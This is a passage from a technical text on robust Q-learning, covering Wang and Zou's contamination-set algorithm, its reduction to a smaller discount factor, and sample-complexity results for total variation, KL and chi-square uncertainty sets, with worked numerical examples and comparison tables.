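The algorithm that Wang and Zou published in 2021 is Q-learning for the R-contamination set, in which nature may send a share $R$ of all transitions wherever it likes. After a transition from $s_t$ under $a_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the learner changes one entry of its table:

$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)=\eta_t\Big[r_t+\gamma(1-R)\,V_t(s_{t+1})+\gamma R\min_sV_t(s)\Big]+(1-\eta_t)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t),$$

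with $V_t(s)=\max_bQ_t(s,b)$ as before. At $R=0$ this is standard Q-learning.

### Why one transition is enough

Wang and Zou derive the target by treating the observed next state as if it were certain, centring a contamination set on it, and computing the worst case over that set. In the earlier example with next states worth 0 and 1, this naive approach gave 0.45 instead of 0.4. With a contamination share of 0.1, its targets still average 0.45, which is now correct because the true worst case is $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0=0.45$.

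The general argument takes one line. Averaging the sampled part of the target over the next state gives

$$\sum_{s'}p^0(s')\Big[(1-R)V(s')+R\min V\Big]=(1-R)\,p^0\cdot V+R\min V,$$

which is the worst case over the contamination set. The worst case is linear in $p^0$ because nature's best move, sending its whole share to the lowest-valued state, is the same for every $p^0$. A total variation adversary instead takes probability away from the best outcomes that an action can have, and the learner can't tell from a single next state which outcomes those are.

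The algorithm also needs no proxy set, because a mixture of two probability distributions is itself a probability distribution and so has no negative entries. The contraction factor is therefore the usual $\gamma$. If two tables differ by at most $d$, their expected next-state values differ by at most $d$, and so do their minima. The targets then differ on average by at most $\gamma(1-R)d+\gamma Rd=\gamma d$, for every $\gamma$ below 1 and every $R$.

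The learner stores one number per state-action pair, as in standard Q-learning. It also needs the lowest state value at every step, and searching the whole table for it would be slow. Because an update changes the value of at most one state, the learner can find the minimum quickly by keeping the state values in a sorted structure, which requires storing one extra number per state.

The minimum runs over all states, including those the learner hasn't visited yet. If the table starts at zero and all rewards are positive, the minimum stays at zero until every state has had at least one update. Until then, the algorithm is standard Q-learning with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$.

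### Convergence and sample complexity

Wang and Zou conclude in Theorem 2 that, under the usual step-size conditions, the table converges with probability 1 to the exact robust Q-function $Q^*_{\mathcal P}$. The proof combines the contraction with a bound on the noise, whose variance is at most $\gamma^2(1-R)^2$ times the largest squared entry of the table. The printed theorem omits the condition that the learner visit every state-action pair infinitely often, which is as necessary here as in standard Q-learning.

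Theorem 3 gives a rate for a constant step size. Write $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon. Up to constants and logarithms, the largest error in the table is below $\varepsilon$ with high probability after

$$\frac{H^5}{\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H\,t_{\rm mix}}{\mu_{\min}}$$

transitions of a single trajectory. Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of steps that the behaviour policy spends on the state-action pair it visits least. It can't exceed one divided by the number of pairs, and it can be far smaller. If a state lies behind 20 correct choices between two actions, a learner that acts at random reaches it about once in a million attempts. The mixing time $t_{\rm mix}$ is the number of steps after which the starting point hardly matters any more, meaning that the distribution of the current state is within 0.25 of its long-run distribution in total variation.

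The proof divides the error into what remains of the initial error, the noise from sampled transitions, and the errors carried into each target from earlier tables. The initial error fades once every state-action pair has had enough visits, and the time this takes depends on the mixing time. The minimum adds no sampling noise because it is the same whichever next state occurs.

For a problem with 16 states and four actions, all state-action pairs visited equally often, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a mixing time of 100, the first term is 640 million and the second is 64,000. The theorem also prescribes a step size of roughly one millionth, before constants and logarithms. These numbers are guarantees for the worst problem of a given size, so they predict the training time on a particular problem poorly. They are more informative about scaling. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the first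 term, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000.

Wang and Zou point out that their bound matches the one for standard Q-learning in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* by Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), whose proof they adapt. Robustness therefore increases the bound by at most a constant factor. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) later lowered the power of $H$ in the standard bound from five to four. They also proved that it can't go lower in the synchronous setting, where a generative model supplies a sample for every state-action pair in each round. The example they use to prove this has only four states. In one of them the agent has two identical actions, and Q-learning overestimates that state's value because it uses the larger of two noisy entries.

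The second term has improved too. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as roughly the time Q-learning on a trajectory needs to start behaving like the synchronous version. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Peng, 2026) replaces it with $h_\star$, the longest expected time to get from one state-action pair to another when the trajectory runs backwards. In Peng's example, a process that almost always alternates between two states, the mixing time can be arbitrarily long, but $h_\star$ is 4.

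| Source | Algorithm | Sufficient number of transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Wei and colleagues | standard | $H^5/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)+H\,t_{\rm mix}/\mu_{\min}$ |
| Li, Wei and colleagues | standard with variance reduction | $H^3/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)+H\,t_{\rm mix}/\mu_{\min}$ |
| Wang and Zou | robust, contamination set | $H^5/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)+H\,t_{\rm mix}/\mu_{\min}$ |
| Li, Cai and colleagues | standard | $H^4/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)+H\,t_{\rm mix}/\mu_{\min}$ |
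| Peng | standard | $H^4/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)+h_\star$ |

All rows apply for $\varepsilon$ up to 1. Variance reduction means estimating the update for a fixed reference table from a large batch of samples, so that only the difference from that table is still noisy. Wang and Zou note that their algorithm could also use it.

### The same policy from a smaller discount factor

The term $\gamma R\min V$ is the same for every state-action pair, which is why contamination acts like a smaller discount factor. The 2021 paper doesn't mention this equivalence, but a short calculation makes it exact. Let $\gamma'=\gamma(1-R)$, and let $Q'$ be the ordinary optimal Q-function under $P^0$ for the discount factor $\gamma'$, with state values $V'$. Insert $Q'+c$, for some number $c$, into the robust Bellman equation. The right-hand side becomes

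$$r+\gamma'\,p^0\cdot V'+\gamma'c+\gamma R\,(\min V'+c)=Q'+\gamma c+\gamma R\min V',$$

because $\gamma'+\gamma R=\gamma$. This equals $Q'+c$ for exactly one value of $c$, so

$$Q^*_{\mathcal P}=Q'+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,\min_sV'(s).$$

The two tables differ by a constant, so the best action in every state is the same in both. The robust policy is therefore the one that standard Q-learning finds in the same simulator with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$.

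Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, state this equivalence as a proposition and cite it as evidence that the contamination set is very limited. The last lines of their proof omit a factor $\gamma R$ from the constant, but this doesn't affect the conclusion about policies. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the same reduced discount factor for processes with a fail state, whose value is always zero, so the minimum is zero and the constant disappears.

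Whether the shorter horizon changes the policy depends on how delayed the rewards are. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a larger one three steps later, and earns nothing afterwards. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=0.2$, $\gamma'$ is 0.72.

| Late reward | Worth at $\gamma=0.9$ | Worth at $\gamma'=0.72$ | Standard choice | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.75 | wait | take 1 now |
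| 3 | 2.19 | 1.12 | wait | wait |

The robust agent discounts the late reward by a further factor of $0.8^3=0.51$, the probability that nature takes over none of the three transitions. For a late reward of 2, waiting is optimal whenever the discount factor is above 0.794, so the policy changes once $R$ exceeds 0.118. Every finite decision process has such a threshold, above which raising the discount factor no longer changes the set of optimal policies. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls it the Blackwell discount factor. As long as $\gamma(1-R)$ is above this threshold, contamination-robust and standard training have the same optimal policies.

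The equivalence also improves on Theorem 3. A learner can run standard Q-learning with $\gamma'$ and add the constant at the end. The constant magnifies errors, so an error of $\varepsilon'$ in $Q'$ can become $\varepsilon'H/H'$ in the robust table, where $H'=1/(1-\gamma')$. Applying the bound of Li, Cai and colleagues to $Q'$ with this stricter accuracy gives a first term of order

$$\frac{H^2H'^2}{\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

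if $\gamma'$ is at least 1/2. In the problem with 16 states and $R=0.2$, this is 8 million transitions, compared with 640 million from Theorem 3. At $\gamma=0.99$ the two differ by a factor of about 43,000. So in this setting robustness can make learning easier, because the adversary makes the distant future matter less.

### What the robust update still adds

A smaller discount factor is enough to find the policy, but an engineer who wants to know its robust value, the reward the controller will collect at worst, must also add the constant. For the machine that breaks down with probability 0.1, standard TD learning with the discount factor $0.9\times0.95=0.855$ gives values of 6.00 and 4.48. Adding the constant, $0.45\times4.48=2.02$, to each gives the robust values of 8.02 and 6.50 from the previous section.

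For a fixed policy, the constant depends on the policy's value in its worst state, so adding it can change which of two policies ranks higher. Suppose that at $\gamma'=0.72$ one policy is worth 3 in the starting state and 0 in its worst state, while another is worth 2.5 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the constant is 1.8 times the worst-state value, so the robust values in the starting state are 3 and 4.3. The second policy has the higher robust value there, even though its value at $\gamma'$ is lower. Such a reversal cannot affect the optimal policy, because that policy has the highest value in every state.

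The designer should also use the smaller discount factor only for training. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* recommends using the original one to set constraint limits and to test the policy in shifted environments, because the task itself hasn't become shorter.

A bigger change is to let the share vary between state-action pairs. With $R_{s,a}$ in place of $R$, the target is still unbiased and the contraction factor is still $\gamma$, so the convergence argument goes through unchanged. But the last term now differs between actions, and no single discount factor can replace it. Compared with the standard update, a pair loses

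$$\gamma R_{s,a}\,\big(p^0\cdot V-\min V\big),$$

which is large for actions that the designer distrusts and that have a lot to lose. In the choice between action A, which always leads to the state worth 5, and action B, which leads to 10 or 1, a common share of 0.2 left B ahead by 4.4 to 4.0. If the designer trusts the simulator more for A and sets its share to 0.05, A is worth 4.75 and wins. As with the ℓ2 ball, the information about which actions are risky has to come from the designer.

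Fixing the value of terminal states at zero amounts to setting $R=0$ there. If the worst state has a negative value, every step before the end carries a penalty of $\gamma R\,|\min V|$, which favours short episodes, as the ℓ2 penalty did. This penalty is reasonable if nature can interfere at every step. A smaller discount factor would not reproduce it.

### Starting from a transformer's prediction

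Robust Q-learning usually starts from a table of zeros. In *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026) start it from a predicted table instead. They fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict a maze's robust Q-table from a text description, and robust Q-learning then corrects the prediction. Their mazes measure 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 squares, with $\gamma=0.7$. For each size, they trained the model on 30,000 examples with a single contamination share (0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively) and evaluated at shares from 0.1 to 0.9.

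In the plots for the two larger sizes, the error falls to zero sooner when learning starts from the predicted table than when it starts from zeros, but the paper doesn't report the size of the speed-up. Generating the data and training the model took about 20 hours per maze size, so the method can only save time for someone who has to solve many similar mazes. The prompt contains the complete map, which is enough to run robust value iteration directly if each move has a predictable result. At $\gamma=0.7$, seven sweeps cut the error by more than a factor of ten.

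The error in the table is a weak measure of success here. At $\gamma=0.7$ and $R=0.5$, the smaller discount factor is 0.35, and the goal's reward of 5 adds only about 0.0001 to the value of a square ten moves away, so a table that is almost exact can still send the agent in the wrong direction.

Banerjee and Tsukamoto also bound the error during training. For their first bound, they insert the error of BERT's prediction into the finite-time analysis of Wang and Zou. That analysis requires a step size below $1/\log(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T/\phi)$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\phi$ sets the probability of failure. For a maze of 81 squares this limit is below 0.23, but the experiments use a step size of 0.9. They call the bound overly conservative, because a better starting table reduces only the part of it that shrinks with training.

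Their tighter bound uses conformal prediction, which records the errors on sample tasks and takes a high quantile of them as the bound for a new task of the same kind. The bound still requires some knowledge of the transition probabilities, because the part that shrinks with training depends on how often the learner visits the rarest state-action pair. The chance of failure also adds up over the training steps. They computed error curves for 2,000 mazes, so the smallest possible failure probability per step is 1/2001. A guarantee that holds throughout training with 90% probability can therefore cover only about 200 steps.

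## Robust Q-learning for total variation, KL and chi-square sets

A contamination-robust learner needs only one observed next state per update because the worst case over its uncertainty set is linear in $P^0$. The worst cases for total variation, Kullback-Leibler (KL) and chi-square sets are not linear in $P^0$, so updating from a single next state in the same way gives a biased target, and the Q-table converges to the wrong values. Some algorithms reduce the bias by sampling many next states from the same state-action pair. Others store extra quantities alongside the Q-table, or replace some of the observed next states before the update.

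### The bias of a one-sample target

Action B leads to the state worth 10 or the state worth 1 with equal probability, in a process whose worst state is worth 0. At a radius of 0.2, B's worst-case value under total variation is 3.5. If a learner treats the observed next state as certain and centres a total variation set on it, the worst case moves 0.2 of the probability to the worst state. The learner then computes 8 when it observes the state worth 10 and 0.8 when it observes the state worth 1. The average is 4.4, which is B's value under contamination. A learner that uses this target throughout therefore solves the contamination problem, which has a milder adversary, instead of the total variation problem.

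For KL and chi-square sets, a target computed from one sample is not robust. These sets never give positive probability to an outcome with nominal probability zero, so if the nominal distribution makes one outcome certain, the set contains only that distribution. The targets are therefore 10 and 1, which average 5.5, B's ordinary expected value. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that the robust update also becomes ordinary Q-learning for a family of divergences, whatever the radius.

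More samples help. The learner can request several next states from the same pair, count how often each occurs, and compute the worst case around these frequencies, which gives the *plug-in estimate*. Its averages for action B are as follows.

| Next states per estimate | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.40 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 4.49 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 3.61 | 3.87 | 3.29 |
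| 8 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 2.97 |
| True worst case | 3.50 | 3.49 | 2.75 |

Every estimate is too high. With two sampled next states, both are the same half of the time, and B then looks riskless. The error is upward in general because all three worst cases are convex functions of the nominal distribution. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over random frequencies is never below its value at the true ones, so a learner with small batches overestimates the worst-case value on average.

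### Removing the bias with random batch sizes

Liu and colleagues published a robust Q-learning algorithm in 2022 that removes this bias with a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo. Let $b_j$ be the average plug-in estimate from $2^j$ next states. For action B under KL, $b_0$ to $b_3$ are the entries 5.50, 4.13, 3.29 and 2.97 in the last column, and the limit is 2.75. This limit equals the first entry plus all later changes:

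$$b_\infty=b_0+\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(b_{j+1}-b_j).$$

Because a learner can't compute infinitely many changes, it can pick one at random and scale it up. The algorithm works as follows for each state-action pair.

1. It picks a level $j$ with probability $p_j=g(1-g)^j$, where $g$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
2. It requests $2^{j+1}$ next states from the generative model.
3. It computes the plug-in estimate for the whole batch and subtracts the average of the estimates for the two halves. The result, $\Delta_j$, has the average $b_{j+1}-b_j$.
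4. It uses $r+\gamma\,[V(s'_1)+\Delta_j/p_j]$ as the target, where $s'_1$ is the first next state in the batch.

Dividing by $p_j$ corrects for how rarely the learner picks level $j$, so the average target is exactly the robust one, but individual targets are noisier than before. With $g=5/8$ and $j=0$, a batch with one good and one bad next state gives $\Delta_0=2.75-5.5=-2.75$. Dividing by $p_0=0.625$ gives −4.4, so the estimate is 5.6 if the good state came first and −3.4 if the bad one did.

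The choice of $g$ determines the expected number of samples per update. Each level's batch is twice as large as the previous level's and $1-g$ times as likely, so this number is infinite if $g$ is at most 1/2. Liu and colleagues chose $g$ below 1/2. In *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) chose $g$ between 1/2 and 3/4, where the upper limit keeps the variance of the target finite. At $g=5/8$, an update takes five next states on average. Their method also treats rewards as random, which requires another five samples on average.

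Wang and colleagues ran both versions 300 times on an inventory problem with $\gamma=0.7$. Their version had a smaller error for the same number of samples and varied much less between runs. Liu and colleagues' version occasionally used a huge number of samples for one update, which appears as horizontal jumps in the plotted error curve.

Their theorem applies only if the radius satisfies $1-e^{-\sigma}\le p_{\min}/2$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability of any next state or reward. In the inventory problem, demand takes eight equally likely values, so the largest permitted radius is 0.065. The algorithm still converged in the experiment with a radius of 0.5, which supports their conjecture that the restriction is unnecessary. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025)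 lists a later multilevel method that also covers total variation and chi-square sets.

### Accepting a small bias

Random batch sizes are awkward to implement, and a small bias may do little harm. In *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) therefore use the plug-in estimate directly, with a fixed batch of $n$ samples per pair in each round. Write $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon again. After $k$ rounds, the largest error in the table is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

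$$\frac{H^3}{k}+\frac{H^2}{p_{\min}^3\,n}+\frac{H^{5/2}}{p_{\min}\sqrt{nk}}.$$

The first term is the remaining error from the initial guess, and the last is sampling noise. The middle term is the bias, which only larger batches can reduce. The bias falls as $1/n$, while the noise falls as one over the square root of the total number of samples, and this difference keeps the number of samples needed manageable. If the learner sets both $n$ and $k$ proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, all three terms are of order $\varepsilon$. The total number of samples then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as for standard Q-learning.

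A second version of the algorithm uses variance reduction. It divides training into epochs, each of which begins with a reference table $\hat q$. One large batch gives an accurate estimate $\tilde T(\hat q)$ of the robust backup of this table. The learner then runs many updates with small batches, whose targets are

$$\hat T(Q)-\hat T(\hat q)+\tilde T(\hat q).$$

Both terms with $\hat T$ use the same small batch, so most of their errors cancel as long as $Q$ is close to $\hat q$. Each epoch halves the guaranteed error and uses a large batch four times the size of the previous one. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, seven epochs are enough. The sample complexity falls by a factor of $H$.

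Wang and colleagues' bounds for these two batch methods do not grow as the radius shrinks, unlike earlier bounds for KL sets. The earlier multilevel bound, for instance, contains a factor $1/\sigma^4$, although a robust problem with a tiny radius is almost the same as the standard one and should take about as many samples. But the new bounds hold only when $\sigma<p_{\min}/24$. For action B, with $p_{\min}=0.5$, the radius must be below 0.021. With $p_{\min}=0.1$ it must be below 0.0042, at which nature can lower an expected value by only about 9% of a standard deviation. The theorem thus covers agents that need only slight protection, and it does not apply to any problem at the radius of 0.2.

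The dependence on $p_{\min}$ arises because the learner has to know every outcome that can occur to compute the worst case, and finding an outcome of probability $p_{\min}$ takes about $1/p_{\min}$ samples. Suppose an action leads to a disaster with probability 0.001. A KL set of radius 0.05 includes models that raise this probability to 0.023. But a batch of 100 next states contains no disaster 90% of the time, and the plug-in estimate then gives the disaster probability zero at any radius. Total variation avoids this problem because its uncertainty set always includes models that move probability to the worst state of the whole process, even if the action cannot lead there in the training environment.

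Wang and Zhang object that using large batches is effectively estimating the transition probabilities of every state-action pair, so the method isn't model-free in the usual sense. The method does save memory, because the learner can discard each batch after the update. But like the multilevel method, it needs repeated draws from the same pair, which a single trajectory doesn't supply.

### Learning extra quantities on a faster time scale

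The dual formulas for KL and chi-square sets replace the search over distributions with a search over one or two numbers. A learner can store these numbers, called *dual variables*, for each state-action pair and improve them a little with every observed transition. The dual variables have to settle faster than the Q-table so that they are nearly optimal for the current Q-values whenever the learner uses them. Step sizes that shrink at different speeds achieve this, and methods that use them are called two-time-scale or three-time-scale algorithms.

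The errors are now in the opposite direction from those caused by small batches. The worst case is the maximum of the dual formula over the dual variable, so any value other than the maximizer gives a lower result. Until the dual variable converges, the target is too pessimistic on average.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, change the problem first. The gradients of the dual can be unbounded if the set has a fixed radius, so gradient steps may fail to converge. They therefore let nature choose any distribution, but charge it for the divergence from the nominal one:

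$$\min_q\big\{q\cdot V+\lambda\,D(q,p^0)\big\}.$$

A large $\lambda$ makes deviations expensive and the agent less robust. For the chi-square divergence, an observed next state of value $v$ contributes

$$J(\eta;v)=\eta+\lambda-\frac{[\eta+2\lambda-v]_+^2}{4\lambda}$$

to the dual, where $\eta$ is the dual variable and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The worst case is the largest possible average of $J$. This average is linear in $p^0$, so one next state gives an unbiased value and an unbiased gradient. The gradient step is

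$$\eta\leftarrow\eta+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{[\eta+2\lambda-v]_+}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

As long as the bracket is positive, this update moves $\eta$ a fraction $\alpha/(2\lambda)$ of the way towards $v$, so the dual variable is a running average of the observed next-state values. For action B it settles at 5.5. With $\lambda=2.52$, the formula then gives 7.99 after the good state and −1.01 after the bad one. These average 3.49, which is the worst-case value at a chi-square radius of 0.2.

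The match holds for this action but not in general. If nature doesn't reduce any probability to zero, the penalised worst case is the mean minus $\mathrm{Var}/(4\lambda)$, while the worst case at a fixed radius is the mean minus $\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}}$. Doubling the standard deviation of an action's outcomes quadruples the deduction in the penalised problem but only doubles it in the fixed-radius problem. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of starting states, every radius has some $\lambda$ that gives the same optimal value. This doesn't guarantee that the two Q-functions or policies are equal, and a designer who starts from a radius still has to find the right $\lambda$.

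With a generative model, their algorithm takes many gradient steps on $\eta$ before each update of the Q-table. Each loop needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, so the total is of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. On a single trajectory, the learner updates $\eta$ and $Q$ for the current pair once per transition. The analysis of this version also assumes that the dual has at least some minimum downward curvature at its maximum, which they verify for chi-square. Jiao and Li give its sample complexity as of order $1/\varepsilon^3$.

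Liang and colleagues keep the fixed radius and work on a single trajectory. For a chi-square set, they use the dual

$$\min_q q\cdot V=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\,[\eta-V(s')]_+^2}\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is a draw from the nominal distribution. One next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation but not of its square root. So the learner keeps two running averages for each pair, $Z_1$ of $[\eta-V(s')]_+^2$ and $Z_2$ of $[\eta-V(s')]_+$, and updates them fastest. At medium speed it moves $\eta$ in the direction of the gradient, $1-\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,Z_2/\sqrt{Z_1}$. Slowest of all is the Q-table, with the target

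$$r+\gamma\big(\eta-\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\sqrt{Z_1}\big).$$

For action B, $\eta$ settles at 15.56 and $Z_1$ at 121.5, and the expression in brackets is again 3.49. In the paper's experiments, the three step sizes shrink roughly as $t^{-0.6}$, $t^{-0.8}$ and $t^{-1}$.

Liang and colleagues prove that the table converges to the exact robust Q-function with probability 1, for chi-square and related divergences that include KL as a limiting case. The theorem gives no convergence rate. In a small grid world with $\gamma=0.9$, the estimated value of the starting state approached the true robust value about as quickly as with a method that estimates the whole kernel, while the estimate from Liu and colleagues' multilevel algorithm was still far from the true value.

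Mandal and colleagues remove the square root with the identity $\sqrt z=\min_{u>0}\{z/(2u)+u/2\}$, which adds a second dual variable but makes the expectation enter linearly. With linear function approximation, they derive a trajectory length of order $1/\varepsilon^6$.

Wang and Zhang do without a dual variable. Their starting point is the approximation for small KL sets in which the worst case is the mean minus $\sqrt{2\sigma}$ standard deviations. For each state-action pair, the learner keeps a running average $m$ of the next-state values and another, $w$, of their squares, and updates the Q-table more slowly with

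$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\big(r+\gamma m-\gamma\sqrt{2\sigma}\sqrt{w-m^2+c}-Q\big).$$

The small constant $c$ prevents problems when the variance is zero. For action B, $m$ tends to 5.5 and $w$ to 50.5, which gives a worst case of 2.65 if $c$ is negligible. The algorithm needs only one next state per pair in each round, but it must sample every pair, so it requires a generative model.

Their main result, from May 2026, is a central limit theorem. After many rounds, the table's error is approximately normal, and its standard deviation falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The theorem also gives the covariances, so an engineer could attach a confidence interval to a learned robust value. The theorem assumes that every state has a single best action.

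Such an interval surrounds the solution of the approximate equation, not the exact robust value. The two can differ by up to $\gamma\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ times the spread of the approximate Q-function, and more training doesn't narrow this gap. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.005$, the gap can reach 4.5% of the spread.

The contraction proof for the approximate operator also requires $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\sigma})<1$. This condition has the same form as Roy and colleagues' condition for the ℓ2 ball and is similarly strict, limiting the radius to 0.0062 at $\gamma=0.9$ and to 0.00005 at $\gamma=0.99$. Wang and Zhang regard it as a worst-case requirement and report that their results hold for much larger radii in many problems.

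### Redirecting observed next states

For total variation, Jiao and Li showed how to turn a draw from the nominal kernel into a draw from the worst-case kernel. The worst-case kernel takes probability $\sigma$ from an action's highest-valued next states, moves it to the lowest-valued state in the process, and leaves the rest unchanged. The learner can apply the same change to the next states it observes, then use the altered state in the ordinary Q-learning target.

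For action B at a radius of 0.2, this affects 40% of the arrivals at the good state. Whenever the learner observes the state worth 10, it therefore tosses a biased coin, and with probability 0.4 it continues as if it had observed the state worth 0. It never alters the state worth 1. The average is

$$0.5\times(0.6\times10+0.4\times0)+0.5\times1=3.5,$$

the exact worst case from one sample at a time.

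The coin's bias and the threshold above which outcomes count as the best ones depend on the nominal probabilities, so the learner has to estimate them. For each pair it keeps an interval that contains the threshold, and shrinks it by bisection:

1. The interval starts slightly below zero and ends at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible value for rewards between 0 and 1.
2. Over a fixed number of visits to the pair, the learner counts how often the next state's value exceeds the midpoint.
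3. If the share is more than $\sigma$, the threshold lies higher, and the midpoint becomes the new lower end. If it is less than $\sigma$, the midpoint becomes the upper end. If the two are equal, both ends move there.
4. The learner repeats this until the interval is short enough.

At $\gamma=0.9$, the interval for action B starts at −0.1 and ends at 10. Half of the next states exceed every midpoint, so the lower end keeps rising, and after ten halvings the interval is shorter than 0.01. The learner now keeps next states with values up to the lower end and redirects those above the upper end. Next states with values inside the interval it redirects with probability

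$$\frac{\sigma-\hat p_R}{\hat p_L-\hat p_R},$$

where $\hat p_L$ and $\hat p_R$ are the estimated shares of next states above the lower and upper ends. For B these are 0.5 and 0, and the probability is 0.4 as required.

An interval is safer than a single estimated threshold because the share of next states above a threshold can jump when the threshold changes slightly. A threshold of 9.99 instead of 10 would redirect all arrivals at the good state instead of 40%. With the interval, the total redirected share is right even if the threshold is slightly off, and all states inside the interval have almost the same value. Errors in the estimated shares still matter. If the learner has seen the good state in 47% of the visits, it redirects 43% of the arrivals, and the average is 3.37.

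Another complication is that the threshold depends on the values, which change during training. Jiao and Li therefore divide training into stages. At the end of stage $k$ the learner stores the current state values as $V_k$. During stage $k$ it uses every observed transition twice. It estimates the thresholds for $V_{k-1}$, and it takes a Q-learning step towards the target

$$r_t+\gamma V_{k-2}(s'_{t+1}),$$

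where $s'_{t+1}$ is the altered next state, based on the thresholds for $V_{k-2}$ from the stage before. The values in the target are thus always two stages old, but they stay fixed while the learner estimates and uses their thresholds.

Each stage resembles one sweep of robust value iteration, but because of the delay, the error shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ only every two stages. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this takes at least 88 stages. The first stage alone takes more than a third of all transitions, even though its target contains only the reward because the stored values are still zero. This adds a constant factor that the theory omits but that might matter in practice. The step sizes and the number of visits per bisection step also depend on $\mu_{\min}$, the long-run share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair, which a learner rarely knows in advance.

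### Sample complexity and the lower bound

The table gives the number of transitions sufficient for an error of at most $\varepsilon$, omitting constants and logarithms. It extends Jiao and Li's comparison to include the batch and dual-variable methods. $S$ is the number of states, $M$ the number of state-action pairs and $t_{\rm mix}$ the mixing time. "Estimated kernel" means methods that count transitions and then run robust value iteration.

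| Method | Data | Uncertainty | Memory | Sufficient number of transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated kernel, Panaganti and Kalathil | generative model | total variation | $SM$ | $SMH^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Estimated kernel, Shi and colleagues | generative model | total variation | $SM$ | $MH^2/(\varepsilon^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\})$ |
| Multilevel estimate | generative model | KL, small radius | $M$ | $MH^5/(\varepsilon^2\sigma^4p_{\min}^6)$, on average |
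| Fixed batches | generative model | KL, small radius | $M$ | $MH^5/(\varepsilon^2p_{\min}^3)$ |
| Batches with variance reduction | generative model | KL, small radius | $M$ | $MH^4/(\varepsilon^2p_{\min}^3)$ |
| Dual variable | generative model | chi-square penalty | $M$ | $MH^7\max\{H^4/\lambda^2,\lambda^2\}/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Dual variable | single trajectory | chi-square penalty | $M$ | $H^9(H^6+t_{\rm mix}^3)/(\mu_{\min}^9\varepsilon^3)$ |
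| Redirected next states | generative model | total variation | $M$ | $MH^3/(\varepsilon^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\})$ |
| Redirected next states | single trajectory | total variation | $M$ | $H^3/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\})+H\,t_{\rm mix}/\mu_{\min}$ |

The rows concern different problems, so a smaller entry doesn't always mean a better algorithm. Jiao and Li also list a 2021 result by Zhou and colleagues for KL sets with an estimated kernel, which they say grows with $H^2$ and a constant that depends on the nominal kernel. Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of batch methods, give the same result as $H^4$ times a factor exponential in $H$. The difference matters because an exponential factor would make the bound useless at $\gamma=0.99$.

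The bounds for the single-trajectory methods differ enormously. For the earlier problem with 16 states and four actions, where $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the mixing time is 100, a radius of 0.2 gives a bound of about 32 million transitions for redirected next states and about $4\times10^{34}$ for the dual variable. The second bound reflects the proof technique more than the algorithm, since no one would expect a problem of this size to need so much data.

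For the same problem, the best bound for standard Q-learning is about 64 million, twice the robust one. The reason lies in the factor $\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}$, which comes from the range of the robust values. Let $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest of them, with rewards between 0 and 1. From any state, nature can send at least a share $\sigma$ of the transitions to the worst state, as a contamination adversary would. Hence

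$$V_{\max}\le1+\gamma\big[(1-\sigma)V_{\max}+\sigma V_{\min}\big],$$

and since $V_{\min}$ is at least zero, rearranging gives

$$V_{\max}-V_{\min}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}.$$

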